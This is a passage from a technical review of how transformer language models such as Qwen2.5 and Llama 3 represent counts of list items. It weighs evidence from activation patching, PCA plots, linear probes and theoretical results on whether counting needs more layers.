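The CI scores of 0.10 to 0.16 with the question last are a problem for a general claim about running counts. They do look worse than they are, because the models were much less confident in this condition to begin with:

| What is copied, question-last | Qwen2.5, predicted | Qwen2.5, old | Llama 3, predicted | Llama 3, old |
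|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| One item | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Two items, no comma | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| The comma between two items | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Two items and their comma | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Before patching, Qwen2.5 gave the right number a probability of only 0.40. If the patch worked perfectly, the probability of the predicted total would rise to 0.40 and that of the old answer would fall to 0.05, giving a CI of only about 0.35. A score of 0.16 is therefore nearly half of what one could expect.

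The starting probability of 0.40 is oddly low. Both models count more than 90% of monotypic lists correctly when the question comes last. The zeroing test also put the question last, and erasing the last item there lowered the probability of the right number by 0.95, so that probability must have started at 0.95 or higher. The prompts or the lists must have differed between these experiments, so it's risky to combine their results.

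Even allowing for low confidence, the results don't show continued counting in Llama 3. When two items and their comma are copied, the predicted answer falls to zero. The old answer does too, which doesn't fit well with the view that the model ignores the stored numbers and adds up the apples at the end. The text still contains the same apples, so the patch shouldn't have changed a simple tally. More likely, the copied activations disrupted the process without setting a new count.

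In Qwen2.5, copying two apples without their comma raises the probability of the predicted answer to 0.37, almost as high as the model's normal confidence in a right answer. The model seems to continue some form of counting even before it reaches the question. Copying the comma too lowers the probability to 0.10, the opposite of what happens when the question comes first, and neither account explains why.

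Other work suggests why the order of the question and the list could matter. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) studies tasks in which Llama-70B has to pick out the items of a list that match a description, such as fruits, and in some cases count them. When the question comes after the list, a small set of attention heads selects the matching items from the position where the model answers. When the question comes first, these heads matter much less, and the model relies more on a mark stored in each item that says whether it matches. A model could likewise count item by item when the question comes first, and do more of the counting at the end when it comes last.

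The box task of Tang and colleagues supports the same conclusion, since they also put the question last. But the evidence from such tasks is mixed. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* applied its copying procedure to Gemma on a similar task, in which objects swap places. Copying the activations of the last swap moved the model's answers towards the locations in the other history in 28% to 59% of the questions, depending on the condition, compared with 13% to 39% in the control. So some models may carry part of the current state forward on such tasks too.

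In counting tasks, the evidence that models keep a running count is therefore strong when the question comes before the items. When the question comes after them, the evidence is mostly from one condition in Qwen2.5.

### Separate counts for each kind of item

In mixed lists, the number can depend on which items came before, not only on how many. Hasani and colleagues used lists grouped by kind, such as two apples, then three oranges, then four peaches. CountScope decodes 2 at the last apple, 3 at the last orange and 4 at the last peach, whereas a single count for the whole list would reach 2, 5 and 9. Over 500 arrangements, the count for the item's own kind had a clearly higher average probability than the overall count.

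The count can also start again for a kind that has appeared before. In a list of two apples, three oranges and four more apples, the last apple decodes as 4, although it is the sixth apple. After a very short interruption, such as a single item of another kind, the count doesn't reset and continues from where it was. To see what this rules out, compare the quantities that the last apple's number could reflect. The second list in the table is our own illustration of the short interruption:

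| List | Token position | Place in the list | Apples so far | Apples in the current group | Decoded count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 apples, 3 oranges, 4 apples | 17 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 apples, 1 orange, 2 apples | 9 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 4, if the count continues |

To produce both results, the model must use both the kind of item and how far back the previous items of that kind are. A code for position alone can't produce either result, because it would give the ninth item the same number whatever fruits came before it, and neither the token position nor the place in the list matches the decoded count. Distance from the start of the current group would explain the reset in the first list, but it would give a count of 2 for the second. The total number of apples would explain the second list, but it would give a count of 6 for the first.

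A running count with a limited reach would do this. At each apple, the model could continue from the number at the most recent apples, or start from 1 if none are close enough. This is only a conjecture, and the evidence on distance is thin, because Hasani and colleagues describe a reset after three oranges and a continuation after one other item but give no figures for gaps of different lengths. The case for a true count by kind depends on the continuation, which is the less well documented result, because it rules out the simpler explanation that the model uses distance from the start of the group.

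In a list of nine different fruits, the decoded count at first rises with the item's place in the list. The third fruit decodes as 3 with a probability of 1.00, the fourth as 4 with 0.69, and the fifth as 5 with 0.57. Every fruit would decode as 1 if the model counted each kind separately, so models don't keep separate counts in every list. Later positions are harder to tell apart. The sixth fruit is more likely to decode as 5 than as 6, and the ninth decodes as 9 with a probability of only 0.12, compared with 0.84 in a list of one repeated fruit. Repeated neighbours of the same kind seem to give the model a much more precise count, and without them it relies on a rough overall count.

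If the count resets, the count at the last item also no longer gives the total. In the list with two groups of apples, the model should answer that there are 6, but the count is 2 at the second apple and 4 at the last. The model would have to combine the two groups somewhere else. In mixed lists with repeats, Qwen2.5 correctly answers about 88% of questions about one kind of item, but Hasani and colleagues don't separately report its accuracy when long interruptions divide the items of that kind.

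## Small counts in lower layers, larger counts in higher layers

If each item gets its count from the item before it, and each step takes at least one layer, a count of 9 has to appear deeper in the model than a count of 2. Hasani and colleagues report this pattern, with lower layers encoding small counts and higher layers encoding larger ones. They infer that "higher layers are necessary to represent larger counts". Their evidence comes from plots of the activations at every layer of Qwen2.5-7B and from a version of CountScope that transfers only some of the layers.

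### Activations at each layer

The plots use lists of one repeated fruit, with the question before the list. Each item's vector contains thousands of numbers, so Hasani and colleagues reduce it with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary next most, and so on. Plotting the vectors along the first two directions keeps as much of the variation as two dimensions can. PCA isn't given the counts, so if the items line up in order, the order comes from the activations.

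Hasani and colleagues drew one such plot for each of the 28 layers, with a different colour for each position in the list. The first few positions separate from the rest in early layers, and the later positions separate from each other only in deeper layers. By layer 22, all nine positions are clearly separated. The vectors for the commas and for the generated answer follow the same progression.

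A second analysis compares lists of different fruits using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. For a list of apples and a list of pears, the researchers compared the vector for each apple with the vector for each pear and arranged the results in a square matrix. If the model marks "third" in the same way for both fruits, the third apple should be more similar to the third pear than to the fifth, and the matrix should have higher values on its diagonal. Averaged over the fruits, the diagonal values are higher, first for the small positions and then, in deeper layers, for the larger ones too.

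So part of what distinguishes the positions is common to different fruits, though the diagonal could reflect token position as well as count.

Some of the progression would occur in almost any model. Qwen2.5 uses position only inside its attention heads, so every repeated "apple" token enters the first layer with the same vector, and the layers have to compute any difference between the fourth and the fifth. Only the first apple has no earlier apple to attend to. It may also be a different token, because many models use different tokens for a word that follows a space and one that starts a line. A model can therefore tell item 1 from the others without counting.

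The plots are also weak evidence that a count is absent. If the representations of the eighth and ninth apples differ only along a third direction, they will overlap in a two-dimensional plot even though the difference is available to the model.

### Two processes that would produce the same plots

Consider a very simple running count (our own illustration, not a process that anyone has found in Qwen2.5). Every apple starts with the number 1. In each layer, every apple except the first takes the number that the apple before it had and adds 1. All positions update at the same time, which gives:

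| | Apple 1 | Apple 2 | Apple 3 | Apple 4 | Apple 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After 1 layer | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| After 2 layers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| After 3 layers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| After 4 layers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Each apple's number rises by one per layer until it is correct. After two layers, the first two apples have different numbers and the last three all have a 3. A PCA plot of this layer would show two separate points and a cluster, which would break up one apple at a time in the layers above.

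But a model that computes all the counts in a single layer could produce much the same plots. Suppose an attention head spreads its attention evenly over the apples so far and one other token, such as the first token of the prompt. At the nth apple, that other token gets a weight of 1/(n+1), which is 0.50 at the first apple, 0.33 at the second, 0.11 at the eighth and 0.10 at the ninth. The weight is different at every apple, but it changes about 15 times as much between the first and second as between the eighth and ninth. The small counts would again look separate and the large ones would clump together. If later layers stretched the small gaps, the larger counts would become distinguishable later even though the model had computed them all at once. In their follow-up study, Hasani and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent larger numbers with lower resolution.

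In a low layer, the ninth apple encodes a definite small number, such as 3, in the running count, but an imprecise large number, roughly 7 to 9, in the other process. PCA and cosine similarity can't distinguish the two processes, because they show which items have similar representations but not what number each one encodes. CountScope can in principle, because it outputs a number.

### Transferring only the first L layers

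In the experiments described so far, CountScope transferred a token's activations at all layers. To see how the count develops with depth, Hasani and colleagues replaced the placeholder's activations with those from a list of nine items only in layers 1 to L, for different values of L. From layer L+1 on, the model computed the placeholder's activations itself, starting from the vector transferred at layer L.

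A heatmap shows the results for counts from 1 to 9 and cutoffs L from 5 to 16. With a low cutoff, the bright cells are at the small counts. As the cutoff rises, they move towards the larger counts, and 9 becomes decodable at about L = 16. A second heatmap, for the image model Qwen2.5-VL, shows a similar progression over the same range of layers.

If 1 appears at about layer 5 and 9 at about layer 16, the count rises by eight over 11 layers, or about 1.4 layers per item. This pace is at least compatible with a running count, which would need one layer or more per item.

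The heatmap can't show how strong any of these counts is, because Hasani and colleagues divided each column by its largest value. The brightest cell in every column is therefore 1, whether the original probability was 0.9 or 0.02, and the appendix doesn't give the original probabilities for the partial transfers. When the researchers transferred all the layers, the ninth apple decoded clearly as 9, so that count becomes strong at some depth, but this could happen well above layer 16. The appendix also has no partial transfers for Llama 3 or for InternVL3.5, the other image model in the study, so this part of the evidence comes from two related models.

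The reading of 1 at low cutoffs is also uninformative. The right answer for a single placeholder is 1, so a transfer that carried no count would give the same reading.

The paper also doesn't make clear which activations the researchers transferred, describing the source only as a context with nine items. If they transferred each item in turn, as in the earlier item-by-item readings, the heatmap shows the depth at which the second apple starts to decode as 2, the third as 3, and so on. If they transferred only the ninth item, it shows the number at a single apple climbing from 1 to 9, as the number at the last apple does in the table above. That would be the more striking result, because under the single-layer process the ninth apple should decode as a blurred large number, without climbing through the small ones. But a climb could also come from how the model processes the transferred vector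 after layer L.

### What happens above the cutoff

The model probably reads the count from the placeholder some layers after layer L. In the follow-up study on lists divided by bars, Hasani and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-7B writes down a part's count, its attention to the part's last item peaks in layers 19 to 23. The largest effects of blocking single attention heads were concentrated in layer 22. The model writes intermediate counts in those prompts, so it may read the count at a different depth when it counts in a single pass. But if the depth is similar, a vector transferred at L = 5 goes through layers 6 to 18 before the model reads it, while one transferred at L = 16 goes through only layers 17 and 18.

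Those extra layers run in a prompt without the nine apples. In the original prompt, the ninth apple can attend to the earlier ones in every layer, which may complete its count or refresh it. In the target prompt, the same attention heads have no earlier items to attend to, so they presumably add to the vector what they would add for the only item in a list, which would pull the reading towards 1.

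If a 9 can't be decoded with a cutoff at layer 10, the count may be incomplete because the ninth apple has so far received information from only a few of its neighbours. The count may instead be complete, but in a form that later layers can convert into an answer only when the list is present. Or it may be complete and usable at layer 10, but later layers overwrite it. Only an incomplete count would support the claim that the model computes larger counts in later layers.

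Overwriting would probably affect large counts more than small ones. If the representations of neighbouring large numbers are close together, a disturbance that leaves a 2 readable as 2 can turn a 9 into an 8. A mixture of the two prompts could even produce the entire rise in the readings. Hasani and colleagues found that they could shift an item's count by adding a fixed vector to its activations, so counts behave roughly like points along a path. A vector partway between "9" and "1" might well decode as 5. Raising the cutoff leaves fewer layers to pull the vector towards 1, so the readings would rise with L even if the count of nine had been complete by layer 5. This is a conjecture, but the published results don't rule it out.

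The experiment puts an upper limit on the depth. If a 9 is decodable with a cutoff of 16, the information needed to produce it was present by layer 16. This assumes that the original probability, which the heatmap doesn't show, was more than negligible. The experiment doesn't set a lower limit, because a failure at a lower cutoff has several possible explanations.

Results from the image model hint that some of the delay comes from the reading method. A separate vision encoder processes the image before the language model's first layer, and every region of the image can attend to every other. Hasani and colleagues suggest that this lets the encoder combine information across the whole image. An object's activations could therefore contain information about all the objects from the start, so the model would not need to step from one object to the next. Yet the counts become decodable over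 the same layers as in text, 5 to 16. Perhaps the language model needs those layers to put a count into a usable form, wherever it came from. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because nobody has shown that this model's encoder produces a finished count.

### Decodable later, computed later, or stored only higher up

The weakest of several readings of the claim that small counts are in lower layers and larger counts in higher layers is that larger counts become decodable later. This is well supported for Qwen2.5-7B, where PCA, cosine similarity and CountScope give the same order. But it depends on the method, because linear probes can predict the count from almost the first layers. The count only later becomes prominent enough to show up in a plot, or robust enough to survive a transfer to another prompt.

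A stronger claim is that the model computes larger counts later. The pace of about 1.4 layers per item fits this, and so do the experiments in which the model continued counting from copied items, since they show that later numbers can depend on earlier ones. But in the newer models studied in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, activations copied from a sequence of about 30 items affected later items only when inserted by layer 8 or 9. A count of around 30 was apparently available to the next item by then, which is too early for a process that needs a layer for each item. Qwen2.5 may work differently from these models.

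Qwen2.5's answers don't follow a strict schedule either. A counter that ran out of layers would give the same answer for every list above a certain length, just as the last three apples in the table all hold a 3 after two layers. In single-pass tests by Hasani and colleagues, the model's answers kept growing up to the longest list of 25 items, for which it answered "25" with a probability of 0.92. It was often wrong on shorter lists, answering "20" for 21 items with a probability of 1.00, and the researchers note a general preference for common numbers such as 15 and 20. The model must therefore get at least an approximate size for long lists without using a separate layer for each item, though it could still count short lists step by step.

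Research on image models also shows that a count can affect a model's output before it becomes easy to decode, so the layer where a probe can read a count may not be the layer where the model computed it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* studies vision transformers trained to count objects, comparing what linear probes can decode at each layer with what patching shows to affect the output. In the middle layers, the object tokens strongly affected the output, although probes could decode the count from them only weakly. At the final layer, probes decoded the count accurately, but from tokens whose influence on the output was not correspondingly strong. CountScope is less exposed to this problem than a probe because it reads the count from the model's own answers, but it measures the effect in a different prompt from the one in which the model counted.

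Researchers could test the stronger claim on the original prompt by blocking the ninth apple's attention to earlier items in all layers above a chosen one. They would have to do the same for the last comma, which also carries the total. If the model still answered "9" with attention blocked above layer 6, the necessary information must have reached those tokens by that layer. If the model could still count lists of three when the block started at a much earlier layer than it could for lists of nine, that would be good evidence that larger counts take more layers to compute. Hasani and colleagues did block attention in the follow-up study, but only on the paths from the items to the written counts and from those counts to the final total.

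At layer 22, the PCA plot separates all nine positions, so 1, 2 and 3 are as visible there as 8 and 9. For small counts, this contradicts the strongest version of the claim, that each count is stored only at its own depth, with small counts in the lower layers and large ones in the higher layers. It is unsurprising that small counts persist, since whatever the lower layers add to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

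There is also causal evidence, though it comes from images. Hasani and colleagues swapped activations in the image model, four consecutive layers at a time, and measured how strongly the right count came through. They conclude that the model stores the count mainly in the middle-to-late layers. Every image had between one and five objects, so if small counts were confined to the lower layers, swapping those layers should have mattered most.

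The strongest version of the claim would require showing that the lower layers contain no information about large counts. A clump in a PCA plot or a failed transfer can't show that, and the success of linear probes in the early layers is evidence against it. Hasani and colleagues don't seem to hold this version. Their follow-up study includes a diagram in which the counts of parts with four, two and three items form in the early and middle layers, and the residual stream then carries them to the middle-to-late layers, where the model reads them.

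## What linear probes find in the first layers

In the simple running count described above, every apple from the third onward holds a 3 after two layers. If models counted only in this way, nothing in their first two layers would distinguish a list of 3 apples from a list of 15. Two papers from May 2026 found that linear probes can tell such lists apart in the earliest layers. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) predicted the number of repeated words with an R² above 0.99 from layer 1 onward in Llama-3.2-1B. In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, Garcia (2026) reports an R² of 0.977 at layer 0 of Qwen3-8B, rising to 0.997 at layer 3. Both papers are mainly about why models answer wrongly even when a probe can decode the count, but their early-layer results seem to contradict the gradual rise that Hasani and colleagues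 describe.

### What R² says about a count

R² compares a probe's errors with those of a constant guess:

R² = 1 − (sum of the probe's squared errors) / (sum of the squared distances of the true counts from their mean)

A probe's R² is 1 if its predictions are perfect, 0 if it always predicts the average count, and negative if it does worse than that. R² depends on the size of the probe's errors relative to the spread of the counts, so an error of half an item barely lowers it when the counts run from 3 to 15 but lowers it a lot when they run from 1 to 3.

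In Garcia's paper, the layer 0 probe has an R² of 0.977 over all prompts but only 0.664 on the easy ones, because their counts vary less. The easy prompts have counts of 1 to 3, while the full set uses 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 12. If each count is equally common, the variance is about 14.5 in the full set and 0.67 in the easy one. The typical (root-mean-square) error is then about 0.58 items overall and 0.47 on the easy prompts, so the probe is slightly more accurate on small counts.

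The table converts the main results in the same way. The Llama and Qwen2.5 rows come from Venkatesh and the Qwen3 rows from Garcia.

| Model and activations | Counts | R² | Typical error, in items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, last token, layer 1 onward | 3–15 | above 0.99 | below 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, last token, layers 1–8 | 3–15 | about 0.70–0.90 | 1.2–2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, last token, best layer | 3–15 | 0.985 | 0.46 |
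| Qwen2.5-7B, last token, final layer | 3–15 | 0.84 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, average over mentions, layer 0 | 1–12 | 0.977 | 0.58 |
| Same, easy prompts | 1–3 | 0.664 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-8B, average over mentions, layer 3 | 1–12 | 0.997 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-8B, last token, layer 0 | 1–9 | 0.960 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-8B, last token, layer 2 | 1–9 | 0.994 | 0.20 |

An error of half an item is enough to make rounding unreliable. Garcia tested this by using the last-token probe to override the model's answer, adding a bonus to the scores of the digits nearest the probe's estimate. The answer was right only 65.6% of the time with the layer 0 probe, despite its R² of 0.96, and every time with probes from layer 2 upward.

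### One prompt for each length

Venkatesh probed the model at the last token of the prompt, where it produces its answer. Each of the 13 prompts contains a question about how many times "apple" appears, the list with spaces between the words, and an instruction to reply only with the integer. The lists range from 3 to 15 words, with one prompt for each length. At each layer, Venkatesh used ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights, to predict the count in each prompt after fitting it to the other 12.

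A vector with thousands of entries can fit any 13 numbers perfectly, so the probe's score is informative only on prompts left out of training.

Before the first layer, the last token has the same vector in all 13 prompts, so the probe can only predict the average of the 12 counts it was trained on. Leaving out a count moves that average away from it, which makes the squared error (13/12)² ≈ 1.17 times as large as it would be with the mean of all 13 counts. R² should therefore be 1 − 1.17 = −0.17, which is the value Venkatesh reports. The signal therefore arises in the first layer and doesn't come from a leak in the procedure.

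But the signal may reflect prompt length rather than a count. Venkatesh checked that every word in the list is a single token, to rule out errors caused by the way models split text. Each extra "apple" therefore makes the prompt exactly one token longer, so anything that tracks prompt length will predict the count just as well.

A first-layer head at the last token could supply such a signal by spreading its attention evenly, like the head in the previous section. Suppose the prompt has n apples and 40 other tokens. The apples then get n/(n + 40) of the attention, which is 0.07 for three apples and 0.27 for fifteen. The head's output moves towards the "apple" vector in the same proportion. A straight line fitted to this share predicts n with an R² of about 0.99, even when each length is left out in turn. (The 40 is arbitrary, and real heads don't attend evenly, but the share rises smoothly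 for many other attention patterns too.) The head measures the fraction of the prompt made up of apples, without going through them one by one.

Venkatesh also probed lists of different words, but the answer is again the length of the list. These lists always consist of the first n words of the same fixed vocabulary, so the presence of a particular word also reveals the length.

A third kind of prompt, which lists nine apples and one banana and asks for the number of apples, does separate the two quantities. Qwen2.5-3B counts ten repeated apples correctly, but with the banana in the middle of the list it answers 10, as if it were counting every item. The probe results don't cover these lists, but running the existing probe on a few of them would show whether it outputs 9 or 10.

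*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger set of 520 lists, with 40 random selections of common words for each length from 3 to 15. At the last layer, the probes' rounded predictions were correct 92% to 98% of the time in seven models, compared with about 7% when the researchers shuffled the labels. The larger set removes the concern about using only 13 prompts, but the concern about length remains because the question always asks for the number of words in the list.

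One control by Ait Hou and colleagues complicates the idea that probes simply detect a smooth length signal. When they trained a probe on lists of 3 to 10 words and tested it on lists of 11 to 15, its average prediction stayed near 9.9 for every length, in early and late layers alike. The attention share in the example above would have kept rising. When they left out a single length between 11 and 14 and trained on all the others, the probe predicted the omitted length more than 70% of the time. So these probes can predict counts that fall between those in their training data, but not counts beyond them. Venkatesh's leave-one-out test mostly covers the easier case, since 11 of its 13 lengths have neighbours on both sides.

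### An average over every mention

Garcia's prompts are better suited to separating count from length. Each has a passage and a question such as "How many cats are in the passage?" The 4,320 prompts combine six counts with three settings for distractors (similar animals, such as dogs), four passage lengths and three ways of spacing the mentions. A probe that used only passage length should therefore do badly, assuming that "length" means the length of the whole passage, which the paper doesn't make clear. If it means only the filler text, a passage with twelve cats is still longer than a passage with one, so length would help predict the count.

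For the layer-by-layer scores, however, Garcia averaged the activations at all mentions of the animal in each prompt and trained the probe on those averages rather than on a single token's activations. The information available to the probe at layer 0 depends on which activations "layer 0" refers to.

At the input to the first layer, every "cat" has the same vector, so the average of twelve is the same as the average of one. A probe on this average could recover the count only from a side effect, such as a mix of word forms. For example, if the average included the "cats" in the question along with k mentions of "cat" in the passage, "cats" would make up 1/(k + 1) of it.

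Layer 0 is more likely the output of the first layer. Garcia's last-token probe has an R² of 0.960 there, which would be impossible with the input vectors if every prompt ends in the same token, as the −0.17 in Venkatesh's experiment illustrates. After one layer, each mention could have attended to the earlier ones, so it may roughly indicate its place in the sequence. The average of the places 1 to k is (k + 1)/2, which is 3 for five cats and 5 for nine. A probe could therefore recover the total by doubling the average and subtracting 1, even if the model hadn't yet put the total anywhere that it could use. Averaging only over the cats also separates them from the dogs for the probe. Garcia acknowledges that no position in the model holds this averaged vector.

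The last-token probes avoid this problem, and their results are harder to explain away. For counts from 1 to 9, their typical error falls from about half an item at layer 0 to a fifth at layer 2. In a separate test on counts from 10 to 20, R² was 0.990 at layer 0 and 0.999 at layer 2. Layer 2 is probably the third layer, since the numbering seems to start with the output of the first. The simple running count would have reached 4 at most by then. Unless the count can be predicted from passage length, Qwen3-8B must gather information about many items at once.

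Two other results in the paper weaken the evidence for a count in the early layers. A classifier trained to identify the digit from layer-2 activations was right only 47.8% of the time, compared with 100% at the final layer. Part of the gap may come from the method, because a regression needs only one direction along which the count rises, while a classifier has to learn a boundary for each digit. The best layer also varies a lot between models. It is layer 3 of 24 in Pythia-410M but layer 30 of 32 in Mistral-7B, although Mistral's early layers also contain a substantial signal.

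### Readable early, usable later

The probe and CountScope results could both be correct if the two methods detect different things. The first layers may produce a rough quantity that rises with the number of items, perhaps by averaging over the list, and later layers may turn it into distinct numbers. A probe can detect the rough quantity as soon as it exists, because the researcher fits the probe's weights to it. CountScope has no weights to fit, so it works only once the count is in a form that the model's own later layers can use.

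Both methods have been tried on Qwen2.5-7B, so their results can be loosely compared. Hasani and colleagues needed to transfer about 16 layers before CountScope could decode a 9, while Venkatesh's probe has its best R², 0.985, in the early-to-middle layers. But even this probe has a typical error of nearly half an item, although the model counts repeated words mostly correctly over the same range. Either 13 prompts were too few to train a good probe, or the model's answer depends on something more exact than what the probe found. The two methods also read different tokens, the items in one case and the end of the prompt in the other.

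The probe's R² then falls to 0.84 at the final layer, just before the model gives the right answer. By that point the vector has to favour one word over all the others, which it can do without the numbers lying in order along a line. A low R² is therefore weak evidence that a model has lost the count.

*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* probed and edited the same tokens at the same depths in six open models, so its probing and editing results can be compared more directly. At the counted items, a linear probe explained 93% to 99% of the variation in the running count at all four depths tested, starting about a quarter of the way up. Editing the stored counts changed some models' answers at middle depths but never at the earliest depth, so the early count may not be needed for the answer even though a probe can read it.

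The mismatch was even clearer at the last token, which Venkatesh and Garcia both probed. Linear readouts there explained at least 94% of the variation at every depth. But when the researchers pushed the activations along the readout's direction towards a different count, the answer almost never changed. The edits were large enough to matter, since in one model a shift of twenty counts at the last layer covered 57% of the distance between two genuine count states. At this token, at least, the direction a probe finds may be a by-product of counting rather than something the model uses.

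All of these edits used sequences of a single repeated item, so they don't show whether the early readout follows the count or the length. The early edits also changed only the part of the activation that the researchers identified as the count, so they may have failed because the model uses another part.

### Lists of equal length with different counts

The explanation needs a test that it could fail. Otherwise, researchers could attribute any probe's success in the early layers to a feature that only correlates with the count, and any failed patch to a count that the model can't use yet.

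A suitable test would use lists of nine fruits, with the question about apples placed first. The lists would contain two, four, six or eight apples in varying places, and the last item would always be an apple. If every fruit is one token, all the prompts have the same length, and the last apple is always in the same position. Researchers could train a probe on that apple at each layer, and use CountScope or patching on the same apple at the same layers. There are three informative outcomes:

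- **The probe works in the early layers, but the transfer works only later.** This is what the explanation predicts. The early probe should also make sizeable errors, and the larger counts should become transferable last.
- **Both work in the same early layers, for eight apples as readily as for two.** This would refute the explanation. The usable count would be there almost from the start, and the delay that Hasani and colleagues saw would need another cause.
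- **The early probe fails once length is fixed.** Then there would be nothing to reconcile, because the early probes on ordinary lists would have been reading length.

The patch has to be limited to a token that is the same in both lists, because swapping all nine fruits at layer 1 amounts to swapping the text and would change the answer whatever the model had computed. A patch at one early token can also fail because later layers count the remaining fruits again, so it would help to also transfer the activation to a prompt with no list.

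Research on image models has come close to this design, because the number of objects in an image can vary without changing the number of tokens. *Counting Circuits* (2026) swapped activations between pictures that had different numbers of dots but the same layout, and found a strong effect from the image tokens in layers below 15. But it swapped all the image tokens together, so we would expect an early effect even if the model had not yet computed a count. *Getting to the Point* (2026) patched Qwen2.5-VL 7B layer by layer after fine-tuning it to count directly, and found a gradual transition that depended on the number of objects, which fits the later half of the explanation.

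For text, *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* covers the probing half of the test with its mixed sequences. Linear readouts could still recover an approximate count when it varied independently of length, which makes the third outcome less likely. In four of the six models, the readouts came within one item of the count more often than the model's own answer did. But the paper reports no edits on these sequences, and the models answered only 10% to 48% of them correctly, so they may never have formed a usable count. Short lists in Qwen2.5-7B would be better for this test, because that model usually counts one kind of fruit correctly in mixed lists with repeats.

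## Whether counting further requires more layers

In their follow-up study, Hasani and colleagues state that a model needs more layers to count more items, and they attribute this to the architecture rather than a lack of training. This claim is stronger than the finding that larger counts become decodable in higher layers, because a model might finish a count of nine later than a count of two and still have enough layers to count to a thousand. If the claim is right, training could not teach a 28-layer model to count long lists in a single pass.

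### The argument from depth

Because a layer updates all positions at once, a running count needs at least one layer to move from each apple to the next. Let t(i) be the number of layers after which the ith apple holds its correct count. If the first apple holds a 1 from the start, t(1) = 0, and for the later apples

t(i) ≥ t(i−1) + 1, and therefore t(n) ≥ n − 1

If a model counts by passing a running total from each item to the next, one layer per step, a list of thirty apples needs at least 29 layers. Carrying the total from the last apple to the last token of the prompt takes one more, so a 28-layer model that counted this way could not get past 28. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) argues more generally that counting from 1 to n takes n successive updates, and that a transformer can update its state only as many times as it has layers.

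In Qwen2.5-7B, counts become decodable at progressively later layers, from 1 at about layer 5 to 9 at about layer 16. Extrapolating at that pace gives 1 + (27 − 5) × 8/11 = 17 by layer 27, well short of 28. When the model writes down the counts of a divided list, it reads them mainly in layers 19 to 23, and the same extrapolation gives only about 10 to 13 by then.

The derivation is sound, but it applies only to an algorithm that keeps a literal running count, not to transformers in general. Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) derive the same bound of n − 1 layers in *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* and point out this restriction.

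A model can shorten the chain if each item uses more than its neighbour's count. For example, although nobody has found this in Qwen2.5, each apple could add the total held one place back in the first layer, two places back in the second, four places back in the third, and so on. The number of apples each total covers would double with every layer, from 2 to 4 to 8 to 16, so nine apples would take four layers and thirty would take five. Larger counts would still appear in later layers than smaller ones, but 28 layers would be enough for any list that fits in a prompt.

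### Counting in a single layer

Shaffy and colleagues prove that one layer can be enough for counting. Their model has a single attention head, no MLP block and no information about position. Its task is to count the spaces in a string of letters that ends with a boundary symbol, which is the same problem as counting the apples in a list of mixed fruit.

In this example, a list of nine fruits, four of them apples, is followed by an end marker. Ignoring commas, a head at the marker spreads its attention evenly over all ten tokens. If one entry of the value vector is 1 for an apple and 0 for anything else, its average is 4/10 = 0.4, the proportion of apples. Eight apples among nineteen fruits would also give 8/20 = 0.4, so the proportion alone doesn't determine the count. If a second entry is 1 for the marker, which occurs exactly once, and 0 for everything else, its average is 1/10 = 0.1.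 Dividing the first average by the second gives the count, 0.4/0.1 = 4. In the longer list, the second average is 1/20 = 0.05, and 0.4/0.05 = 8. The head processes all the apples in parallel, so this step doesn't need more layers for a longer list.

Something like the marker is necessary, because writing the whole input twice doubles the correct count but leaves every average the same. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) points out that a transformer without positional information therefore can't tell the two inputs apart.

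The division is the difficult step, because the small model can only multiply and add after the attention head. Shaffy and colleagues get around this by giving the marker γ times as much attention as any single fruit. With n apples and m other fruits, the apples' share of the attention is

n / (n + m + γ)

If γ is very large, the denominator hardly depends on the list, and multiplying the share by γ gives roughly n. Here is what happens with γ = 200 in lists that contain only apples:

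| Apples | Share of attention | Share × 200 | Rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0050 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.0244 | 4.88 | 5 |
| 9 | 0.0431 | 8.61 | 9 |
| 10 | 0.0476 | 9.52 | 10 |
| 11 | 0.0521 | 10.43 | 10 |
| 20 | 0.0909 | 18.18 | 18 |

The first mistake comes at eleven. Counting correctly up to twenty takes a γ of about 800, so doubling the range requires about four times the γ.

The theorem generalizes this to lists of up to N items. With ordinary attention, the smallest possible worst-case error is on the order of N²/(N + γ). This error never reaches zero, but a large enough γ brings it below one half, so rounding gives the exact count for every list up to that length. The size of the model's learned vectors has to grow in proportion to N. If the head could sum its inputs instead of averaging them, fixed weights would count exactly at every length. In this model, counting further therefore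 requires larger weights but no extra layers.

Training does not necessarily find such weights. Shaffy and colleagues trained the small model six times on lists of up to 250 items. The rounded answers were right for about 99% of held-out inputs, but only one of the resulting models was right for every possible input. The vectors reached the necessary size early in training, while γ grew much more slowly.

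A language model's output head has a separate vector for each word, so it doesn't have to place the counts on an evenly spaced scale. Shaffy and colleagues prove that, with this kind of readout, the weights can stay bounded however long the list is. But the margin between the correct number's score and the next-highest score becomes tiny. In their trained models, the smallest margin fell from about 0.001 with lists of up to 100 items to about 0.000001 with lists of up to 1,000. A model that counted this way would confuse neighbouring large numbers long before it got the approximate size wrong.

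### Vector size, vocabulary and list length

Yehudai and colleagues ask what else a transformer needs to count how often a given token occurs. They describe two single-layer methods, each with its own drawback.

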